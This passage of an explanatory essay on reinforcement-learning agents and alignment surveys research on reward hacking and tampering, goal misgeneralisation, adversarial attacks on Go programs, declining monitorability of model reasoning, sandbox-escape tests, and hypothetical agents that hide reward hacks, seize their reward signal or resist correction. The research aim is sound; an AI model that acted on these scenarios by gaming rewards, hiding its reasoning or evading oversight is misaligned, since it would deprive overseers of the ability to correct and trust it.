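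Sutton and Barto call the conditions for this kind of failure the "deadly triad": approximating values, learning from one's own predictions, and learning about one way of behaving while following another. OaK needs all three. Its robot has to learn about opening the door while doing something else, so the states it learns from may not occur in the proportions that would keep its estimates stable. Sutton and other researchers have used this understanding to design versions of TD learning that provably avoid the problem in simple cases.

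This is an advantage of understanding the principle, but the guarantees mostly cover values that are weighted sums of fixed features, and OaK would build its own features in a deep network. Sutton and colleagues consider the learning of values and policies perhaps the best understood part of their agent, but they say that off-policy learning (the last part of the triad) and continual learning in non-linear networks still need work. And people can't predict what the agent will do with its estimates just from a proof that the estimates will settle.

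### AIXI, an agent defined by a formula

Some researchers have tried to prove theorems about how any sufficiently intelligent agent behaves. They usually start from AIXI, a formal definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is an extreme example of the programme's distinction between principles and contents, because its definition fits on one line and contains no facts about any particular world.

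AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its world works. It discards the programs that don't match what it has seen so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then gives each available action a score:

score = the sum, over all remaining programs, of weight × future reward that the program predicts

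AIXI predicts the reward for each action by assuming that it will then follow the best plan it can, given what it will learn along the way. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI assigns the shorter one a probability of 80%. It can press one of two buttons, once. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the longer one, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 5. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button.

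No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general method can identify those. But mathematicians can still prove things about it. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, studied a broader class of agents that weigh up possible worlds in this way, and asked when such an agent would serve its designer badly. (They replaced the report with a newer paper in 2019.)

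One of their results is an inequality:

value to the designer ≥ the agent's success by its own measure − misalignment

Misalignment is the average gap between the agent's measure of success and the designer's, over the histories that the agent's behaviour is likely to produce. If an agent can expect to score 2 by its own measure and the misalignment is 0.5, the designer can expect at least 1.5. If the misalignment is 3, the guaranteed minimum falls to −1, which is too low to reassure the designer. A misaligned agent may still be useful, and Everitt and Hutter think most AI systems of the time were useful partly because they were too weak to exploit their flawed goals. The inequality is sound, but designers can't use it without a measurement of misalignment, and they don't have one.

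If an agent's goal is to maximise the reward signal it receives, any history with the highest possible reward at every step is optimal, however the agent obtained that reward. The report's hypothetical example is an automated system administrator that notices that a value in the computer's memory always matches its reward. The agent would raise that value enormously, then encrypt the machine so that nobody could change the value back.

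Everitt and Hutter also show how a different design removes part of this incentive. The agent judges imagined futures by its present reward function instead of predicting what reward signal it will receive. It then gains nothing by changing the signal or the reward function, although it can still benefit from feeding its own sensors false input. This design probably needs an explicit world model, which OaK would have, but the Alberta Plan's agent maximises a reward signal.

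These results are powerful because they hold whatever the agent has learned, but they describe only what would be best for an ideal agent. A real agent might never discover how to tamper with its reward, or might have habits that keep it from trying. Everitt and Hutter caution against drawing strong conclusions about practical agents from such results, but expect agents to get closer to the ideal as they become more intelligent. The big world hypothesis suggests that the gap will always remain large. Designers can still use the theory to identify an incentive to misbehave before any agent is capable enough to act on it, and can start removing that incentive without knowing when such an agent will arrive.

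### What the agent decides for itself

The programme leaves the contents of the mind for the agent to learn, and OaK's agent would even set its own subproblems. Its designers would know how it chooses subproblems, but not which ones it will choose.

An agent that keeps learning can also change after its designers have tested it. The household robot shows how. In the earlier example, it learned to turn the door handle instead of ramming the door, with a bonus weight w̄ of 1, the most that an open door had ever been worth. Now suppose the family gives a series of parties. There are dirty cups everywhere, and for a while an open kitchen door is worth 2.5. Once the house is quiet again, the stopping value is 0.3 + (2.5 − 0.1) = 2.7, and the scores are:

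handle: 0.9³ × 2.7 ≈ 1.97

ramming: 0.9 × (−0.5 + 2.7) = 1.98

The robot now learns to ram the door. Its code is the same as when it passed its test, and nothing has malfunctioned.

In this example, anyone who knows the formula can calculate that the robot's preference changes when w̄ reaches about 2.43, and could set an alarm at 2. Nobody knows of a comparable number to watch in an LLM. But the calculation was possible only because the example had one labelled feature and two ways to open a door. In a real agent with thousands of unlabelled features, the inspector would first have to discover that this feature meant an open door and that ramming the door was an option.

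### Testing an agent that keeps learning

Suppose a system with fixed weights passes 3,000 independent tests without failing. A system that fails 1 in 1,000 tests on average would pass them all only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, at least in situations like those they tested. If the system keeps learning, that conclusion applies only to the version they tested.

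One solution is to test the learning process as well. Developers could make 3,000 copies of the robot, let each one learn for a simulated year in a different household, and count how many develop dangerous habits. Nobody can do this experiment with children, and a learning algorithm that is fast and needs little compute would make it easier. But the simulated households would have to resemble real ones in whatever ways turn out to matter, and Sutton himself thinks any simulation is a small world.

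Developers could also keep testing the robot after release and restore an earlier version if it gets worse. The Alberta Plan's agent has no separate training phase, so there is no natural point at which testing is complete. LLMs reach such a point each time a developer finishes a new version, though an LLM agent's notes and context can still change its behaviour between versions.

Continual learning also has an advantage. Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for brain-like RL agents, points out that a situation doesn't stay new for long to an agent that keeps learning. A robot that keeps learning can correct a mistake with an unfamiliar kind of door after a few attempts, whereas a model with fixed weights can make the same mistake every time.

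Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Irreversible actions matter most for safety, since learning from a disaster comes too late to prevent it. Learning also corrects only the errors that lower the reward. If the robot finds an unintended way to earn reward, which is known as specification gaming, further learning will make that behaviour more common.

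### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test of what researchers can find out about a learned mind, because its learning rule is known and fairly simple, and it learned chess without seeing any human games. If its knowledge were completely alien to humans, that would suggest that agents that learn from experience are hard to understand.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Each layer represents a position as 16,384 numbers. For each concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, the researchers trained a probe, a formula that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of those numbers. They kept the probes simple, with most weights at or near zero, so that accurate predictions would reflect what the network had computed and not what the probe had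 learned to compute.

Probes found many concepts in the network. One predicted the overall score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives to a position, with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Another showed that the network represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The probes' errors could also be informative. In all 12 of the positions where the Stockfish probe most overestimated the score for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately.

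This is encouraging because it suggests that an agent can arrive at some human concepts because they are useful, rather than by copying them. But the researchers had to know which concepts to look for, and chess players had already named them. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to find with this method. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses that information to choose its moves.

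The network's representations also changed during training. The researchers fitted new probes at each stage, but after about 100,000 training steps, probes of the later layers predicted Stockfish's measure of the balance of pieces less accurately. If an agent never stopped learning, inspectors would have to keep checking that their probes still worked, and they might lose track of a concept they had already found.

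### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people didn't already have. They looked for patterns associated with its choice of plan, then kept those that seemed to be absent from human games and that they could teach to another AI system.

The researchers then tested whether four chess grandmasters could learn the concepts. Each player tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king's defences, which made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a lasting advantage.

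| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is weak. Each test had only about 12 to 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, and the second set may have been easier for some players. Schut and colleagues also noticed that the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

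The scores can also be read as a measure of how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero. Even after the lesson, three of the four predicted its move less than half the time. They would presumably do better in ordinary positions, since the researchers had chosen the puzzles to be difficult and unfamiliar. But they are among the best players in the world, and they were predicting a program whose only goal is to win a game they have studied all their lives. Safety inspectors would usually know much less than the agent about the world it acts in.

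### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Knowing that a Go program is superhuman isn't enough to safely predict that it will win, let alone which moves it will make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, purely to exploit KataGo's mistakes. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

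The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo does not detect is in danger until it is too late. Searching more positions helped KataGo only somewhat, and it still lost 72% of the time when it examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

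Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which gave some reason to expect that KataGo would not be exploitable either. But KataGo's training only approximated the ideal, and the proof did not show where it would fall short. The network had learned a flawed way of judging whether a group of stones is safe, and nobody found the flaw by studying the learning rule.

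It was also hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original adversary. After some further training, the adversary won 92% of the time.
- The researchers alternately trained KataGo and its adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat it 81% of the time.
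- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake that all the copies share.

The nine rounds are also relevant to Byrnes's argument. KataGo learned to handle each attack it trained on, but this didn't protect it from variations that people find no harder to defend against. Its weights were fixed during each new attack, however, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent that kept learning between games would have coped. LLMs and image classifiers also fail on inputs designed to fool them, so this weakness isn't specific to systems that learn from experience. KataGo's failures show that superhuman performance and a well-understood training method are not enough to make a system reliable.

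### LLMs that think in words

LLMs do much of their reasoning in human language, which helps people predict their behaviour. An LLM agent often writes out a plan before it acts, and another model can check the text for signs of trouble. The text may leave out what drives a decision, but people can read it without training probes.

This advantage is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

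ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

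An OaK agent would probably start without this advantage. It would plan by comparing the predicted results of its options, and its design doesn't require it to put those predictions into words. A monitor that couldn't interpret them would have to judge the agent by its actions alone. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by asking models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64% of the tests. In the weakest sandbox, ifeng reports, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

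OaK's explicit plans could make up for some of this loss. If inspectors knew what each option meant, a plan such as "open the door, then load the dishwasher" would be as readable as an LLM's reasoning. It might also be more trustworthy, because the agent would choose its actions by comparing the predicted outcomes of such plans. The AlphaZero studies suggest that researchers could work out what some of the options mean, but the agent would keep inventing and discarding options, and nobody has yet tried this on an agent of this kind.

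## Can an agent that learns from reward be given goals that are safe for people?

Nobody yet knows how to use reward to give an agent goals that would stay safe if the agent became much more capable than the people overseeing it. A reward can express a wide range of goals, but designers may leave out something that matters, and an agent may learn a different goal even from the right reward. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such mistakes as they appear. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that this will work only until agents can plan ways to avoid being corrected.

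### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind produced an example by letting a language model help grade its own work. The model received a programming problem in ordinary language and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. A second language model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The first model then wrote a program, and it earned more reward when the program passed more of those tests.

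With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. If the problem were to count the vowels in a word, it could test "sky", "fly" and "rhythm", and a program that always returned 0 would pass. The model's reward rose, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that RL had something to improve. The experiment shows that this kind of gaming can arise, but not how often it would in normal use.

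In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the agent learns a goal that matches the reward only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the agent still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. It had never needed to tell the coin from the end of the level. The failure became much less common when they also moved the coin in a few of the training levels, but designers can do this only for differences they anticipate.

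Byrnes thinks misgeneralisation is especially dangerous in agents that plan. Such an agent judges an imagined future by its value function, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. TD learning keeps the value function close to the reward in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones. His example is that many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce a large reward in their brains, but they act on their learned values instead. Some people with addictions even take medicine that blocks the reward. This is good for the person, but an AI's designer relies on the reward to guide the agent, and an agent with its own learned values might block or rewrite it.

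### Which goals a reward can express

To prevent specification gaming, designers would need a reward that matches their goal exactly. Bowling and colleagues proved when such a reward exists. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The ranking also covers gambles, such as a 50% chance of each of two histories. A reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

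- Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a fixed factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the event.

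The first four conditions come from economics, and together they allow every history to have a numerical value. The fifth makes it possible to build up that value one event at a time:

value of an event and what follows = reward for the event + discount × value of what follows

This is the discounted return, except that the discount can differ between events. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the proof in Lean.

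Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. Suppose the household robot should water a plant once a day, either in the morning or in the evening. It has no clock or soil sensor, so both occasions look the same to it. Let w be the reward for watering and n the reward for not watering. If the robot watered in the morning, it should earn more by leaving the plant alone in the evening, so n must be larger than w. If it didn't, it should earn more by watering in the evening, so w must be larger than n. No values of w and n meet both requirements. A soil sensor solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on whether the soil is dry.

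Limits are harder to express as rewards. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest possible trips with at most a 1% chance of a crash. A slow route has no risk and a fast route has a 2% risk, so the company prefers the slow one. But if the taxi tosses a coin to choose the route, the risk is 1% and the trip is faster on average than the slow route, so the company prefers the coin toss. No reward can produce this ranking, because the expected reward of the coin toss is always halfway between those of the two routes. If the slow route has a higher expected reward than the fast one, it must also have a higher expected reward than the coin toss. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. Such cases matter because people often state safety requirements as limits. A designer can add a penalty for crashes instead, but an agent will accept a higher risk of the penalty if it gains enough speed.

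Abel and colleagues point out that a single reward also can't express goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on one scale. A goal that includes both justice and mercy may be an example.

Even when a suitable reward exists, someone has to find it. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that computes the reward from the ranking, but people would have to supply the ranking. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a designer who can already specify a behaviour can trivially write a reward for it, by giving the agent 1 for the right action in each situation and −1 for any other. But a designer who knew the right action in every situation wouldn't need an agent to discover it. The theorem also covers only which reward fits a goal, not what an agent will learn from that reward. In CoinRun, the reward expressed the designers'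 goal perfectly, but the agent still learned a different one.

Sometimes several rewards work better than one. Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, imagines designing a brain for a bird that must learn to sing. If better singing brings more reward, a bird that sings badly gets little from practising and may go looking for food instead, though it needs the practice most. Birds' brains solve this with two signals. One rewards the part of the brain that controls the song when the bird sings well, and the other makes practice more rewarding for a bird that sings badly. Byrnes suggests something similar for an AI that designs solar panels. The part that chooses what to tell people could have its own reward for clear and honest communication, so that it would have no reason to mislead them for the sake of a better panel. He had no specific plan for building this.

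### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton propose drawing an agent's reward from things the agent can measure, and letting users correct how the reward combines them. They don't expect designers to write a complete reward in advance.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness". A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, including data from the user's wearable devices, and outputs a single number, the reward, which might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent uses RL to find out which suggestions increase that number. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and a second learning process adjusts the network to produce rewards that lead to more satisfaction.

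To make this concrete, suppose the network starts with this daily reward:

reward = steps / 10,000 + hours of sleep / 8

The agent nags the user into walking 20,000 steps a day and sleeping for eight hours, and earns a reward of 2 + 1 = 3. The user is exhausted and complains. The network stops counting steps beyond 10,000, so the agent no longer gains by pushing for more.

This design is attractive because a few human judgements can guide a great deal of learning. Silver and Sutton compare it to the way people set goals for each other and change them when someone games the system. They think that if an agent were told to make paperclips, this design could stop it long before it used up the Earth's resources, because the reward would change when people showed concern. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

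The idea of learning a reward from users predates Silver and Sutton's proposal. In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that one network be trained to predict what the user wants while an agent learns from that network's output. They stated two assumptions: that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Silver and Sutton's proposal also depends on both. Users can easily tell that they are exhausted, but they may not be able to tell how an agent achieved a result.

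### What could go wrong with the fitness agent

Byrnes considers what would happen if a very capable agent maximised such a reward. In one of his examples, the agent attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker registers two steps a second, it counts 172,800 steps a day, and the original formula gives more than 17 for steps alone. Capping the count at 10,000 steps reduces the reward for this, but walking is still not the better choice because the shaker reaches the cap in about 83 minutes. The agent could also drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise and prevent them from switching the agent off. It might understand that the user wanted none of this, but its reward depends on the readings, not on what the user meant.

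Silver suggested in a DeepMind podcast that an agent could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, and change its behavior when it upset them. Byrnes replies that if those signals affect the reward, the agent can earn more by forcing or manipulating people into giving better ones. A mild version of this already occurs in language models trained on human ratings, which, as Farquhar and colleagues note, can learn to tell users what they want to hear.

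Silver and Sutton might answer that the network can always switch to a better combination of signals. Byrnes imagines it adjusting the weights of 100 signals, such as body mass index and company profits. If every setting leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a situation he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", a clever method for choosing the setting doesn't help.

The logic is sound, but Byrnes's examples don't establish that every setting is dangerous, and the network that Silver and Sutton describe isn't limited to adjusting 100 weights. Byrnes replies that if someone spells out exactly how such a network would learn, he will explain how an agent could game it. This doesn't prove that no safe reward exists, and he thinks one probably does. But he says that no one, including him, has a good plan for finding it, and Silver and Sutton's sketch is too short to show otherwise.

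The disagreement then is about whether people can fix mistakes as they appear. RL researchers already work this way. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted an agent to follow the course, but it learned to spin in circles and collect points while its boat was on fire. Designers can stop such an agent, change the reward and train it again.

Byrnes expects correcting the reward to stop working once an agent can foresee it. In the shaker example with the original formula, the agent earns about 18 a day if the user also sleeps for eight hours. If the user discovers the shaker and corrects the reward, the agent goes back to earning about 2. It would therefore gain about 1,600 over the next 100 days by keeping the shaker hidden. A weak agent doesn't think of hiding it, so the user finds and fixes the problem, but a more capable agent does and may succeed. Developers could therefore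 have a long record of successful corrections and still be unprepared for the first agent that evades correction.

This applies only to an agent that cares about rewards far in the future, understands how people would correct it, and is able to stop them. There may also be a period when agents try to hide things and fail, which would warn people, but Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible signs and carry on. Silver and Sutton's comparison with human goal-setting is weakest here. A manager can usually find out that an employee is gaming a target, and can dismiss them. People might not have that power over an agent that plans better than they do.

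### Taking control of the reward

An agent could also intervene directly in how its reward is provided. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine a box with a screen that shows how well the world is going, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. After a while, the agent can explain all its rewards so far either by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees.

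The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward jumps to 1, it has learned that the paper earns as much reward as a perfect world. It would then have a reason to keep the paper there permanently, and to use any available resources to stop anyone from removing it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably behave this way, with catastrophic results, if several assumptions hold. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its world, plan rationally, and understand what it can gain from an experiment. It must not begin with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers wanted, and it must lose little reward by running the experiment. It must also have some way to gain lasting control of its reward, and be able to outwit people who try to stop it.

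The assumptions about planning and bias are the easiest to doubt. An agent might develop useful habits and never try the paper, or it might learn in a way that favours the intended explanation. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, but the Alberta Plan's agent must rely on rough approximations. Still, the programme aims to build agents that explore, learn how their world works and plan for long-term reward, so the more it succeeds, the closer its agents come to meeting the assumptions.

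### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, objects that such arguments confuse reward with what an agent wants. In the RL methods used in practice, Turner says, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. If an action turns out better than expected, the algorithm makes it more likely, and doubling the surprise roughly doubles the adjustment. Nothing in this procedure requires the trained network to think about reward, let alone value it, just as a dog trained with treats may later sit when told to without thinking of a treat.

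CoinRun supports this view, since the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek reward in general. Turner also distinguishes the Coast Runners agent from an AI that decides to take over its own reward signal. Training directly reinforced the boat's circling, but it would never have reinforced the imagined AI's way of pursuing reward. Turner wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet used RL to produce a system that intentionally seeks to maximise its reward.

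*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from a language model trained on real coding tasks in which it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious people and to sabotage research, although the training had not rewarded either. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This fits Turner's argument, because similar rewards for cheating led to very different dispositions. It is not very reassuring, though, because the model that wasn't told this became dangerous without becoming a pure reward-seeker.

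Turner's argument is also weaker when applied to the principles programme than to the systems it was mainly about. The Alberta Plan's agent plans by comparing predicted rewards, so reward is part of its decisions by design, even if its learned values are wrong. Training also favours an agent that works out what will be rewarded whenever doing so brings more reward than following habits.

Turner explicitly left out systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. In the discussion below the essay, someone asked about training a powerful AI for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it could pursue goals in a wide variety of situations. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though not one that would obviously lead to disaster. Silver and Sutton propose something close to this kind of training. The fitness agent also doesn't need to value reward for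 its own sake to be a problem, because if it tries the paint shaker once and the reward is high, training will make it do so again.

### Do developers have to solve reward hacking anyway?

One reader commenting on Byrnes's essay argued that commercial pressure might solve the problem, because agents that game their rewards are not very useful. They write papers that look good but are wrong, and programs that pass tests but don't work. AlphaZero could become superhuman because board games, unlike most real work, leave almost no room for cheating. On this view, developers will have to learn to specify what they want before their agents can become extremely capable, and alignment researchers can then use the same methods.

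Byrnes replied that developers can get useful work without solving the whole problem. They can give a person a reward button to press only when sure the result is good. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the person can check the bank account and wait before pressing it. The agent must be able to learn from rare rewards, but Byrnes expects any very capable agent to do so. The method fails for work that people can't judge even afterwards, such as alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are right. It also fails once the agent can seize the button.

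By 2025, developers had useful models that still gamed their rewards. The reader pointed to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had both learned to cheat on some tasks. Their usefulness counts against the idea that developers must solve reward gaming before AI systems become valuable, but it doesn't show how far such systems can improve without a solution. Byrnes and the reader both expected the companies to fix these faults soon. The reader thought the fixes might not last, and that cheating by more capable agents could then delay progress until someone found a more general solution.

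### Human text as a source of values

Byrnes was less worried about the LLMs of 2025 than about the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. An LLM pre-trained on many considerate replies becomes more likely to give considerate replies. An agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions doesn't automatically copy the behaviour it observes.

Byrnes gives the example of seeing someone queue for ice cream. An agent can learn that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. This is useful if it wants ice cream, but it doesn't make the agent want to queue. Most people feel some pull to follow the norm for its own sake, which Byrnes attributes to social drives built into the brain's reward system. An agent without such drives could understand people's feelings very well and still treat them only as facts to plan around, acting kindly only when that served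 its other goals. Byrnes therefore takes kind behaviour as some evidence of kindness in an LLM, but not in an experience-based agent.

The two kinds of system do learn differently, but this protects LLMs less than it might seem to. Human text contains plenty of fraud and cruelty, which LLMs also learn to imitate. Developers also now use much more RL than they did when LLMs learned almost entirely by imitation, and Byrnes himself saw a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour as the role of RL increased. The model that MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained became willing to sabotage research even though it had learned from an enormous amount of human text.

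Their remedy, however, shows an advantage of starting with human text. They told the model that cheating was allowed, which changed what it learned from cheating. This works only if the model has already learned something about what permission means, so it couldn't be done with an agent that had no language.

Experience-based agents could also learn from human culture, as Javed expects. On Byrnes's account, reading every book on ethics might teach them to predict exactly what would upset people, but it wouldn't give them a reason to care. They would care only if their reward made people's welfare matter to them in itself. The human brain seems to contain such a reward, but nobody knows how it works, and Byrnes is trying to find out.

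### Training agents to be short-sighted

Instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximise, Farquhar and colleagues change how far ahead training makes an agent look. Their method is called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary RL, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. In MONA, the agent is trained to maximise only:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

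The overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, judges how useful the action seems for the future. The agent can therefore learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is a good idea.

Suppose the fitness agent can order a paint shaker today and attach the tracker to it tomorrow, for a reward of 17. With a discount of 0.9, ordinary RL gives the order a value of 0.9 × 17, or about 15. Suggesting a walk, which brings a reward of 1 tomorrow, has a value of 0.9. In MONA, neither action gets credit for tomorrow's reward. The overseer sees no reason for a fitness agent to buy a paint shaker, so it scores the order 0 and suggesting a walk 0.8. The agent learns to suggest the walk without the overseer having to work out what the shaker was for.

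MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only a single step. If the user already has a paint shaker in the garage, the agent can attach the tracker and collect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect and prevent single-step cheating more easily, and that designers should keep each step small enough to evaluate. They prove that an agent in this setup has no incentive to control anything beyond its present situation and the reward and approval for its current action. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about that action.

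The researchers tested MONA on the programming task described earlier. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward than the one trained with ordinary RL, but its programs did better on the tests the researchers had kept back.

In another experiment, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from its own rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The monitor rarely flagged this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

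In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid, but it could earn more reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed data that the original researchers had released for a neural-network version. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary RL, but after MONA it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

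Those figures depend on a perfect overseer. Heath also tried overseers that had to learn from examples what to approve. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have needed more training. The result doesn't show how much an imperfect overseer reduces the agent's ability, or whether cheating would return with more training.

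The overseer also has to approve actions based on whether they look good, without seeing their results. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens otherwise in the loan task, by basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of a model made the final decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality, this time in a form that influenced the fixed copy.

This restriction can keep an agent trained with MONA from learning good strategies that people don't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning to play it. Giving up such moves has no benefit when the reward is as reliable as the score in Go. But when the reward is flawed, a move that no one understands may be brilliant or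 a way to cheat, and people may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought the risks were still limited, but they wanted to have it ready for much more capable systems.

It would be hard to combine MONA with the principles programme. In the TD formula, MONA sets γ to 0, so a person's judgement replaces the value of the next state. But TD learning exists to pass credit back from later successes, and Silver and Sutton want measured rewards because people's advance judgements hold agents back. Byrnes also finds MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable agents will probably need long-term goals, but he regards this as bad news.

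## Would a simple, efficient learning principle make progress more sudden and harder to govern?

A simple, efficient learning principle would make AI harder to govern. Existing rules and proposals mostly rely on detecting huge training runs or progress in predicting text, and an agent built on such a principle might involve neither. It is less clear that progress would be sudden, because that depends on how much work would remain after the principle was found.

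### Byrnes's argument for a jump

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack and nobody has found. Once someone finds it, he expects AI to go quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field. He guesses that this will happen in 5 to 25 years, and his other figures are guesses too:

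| | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same change | 0 to 2 years |
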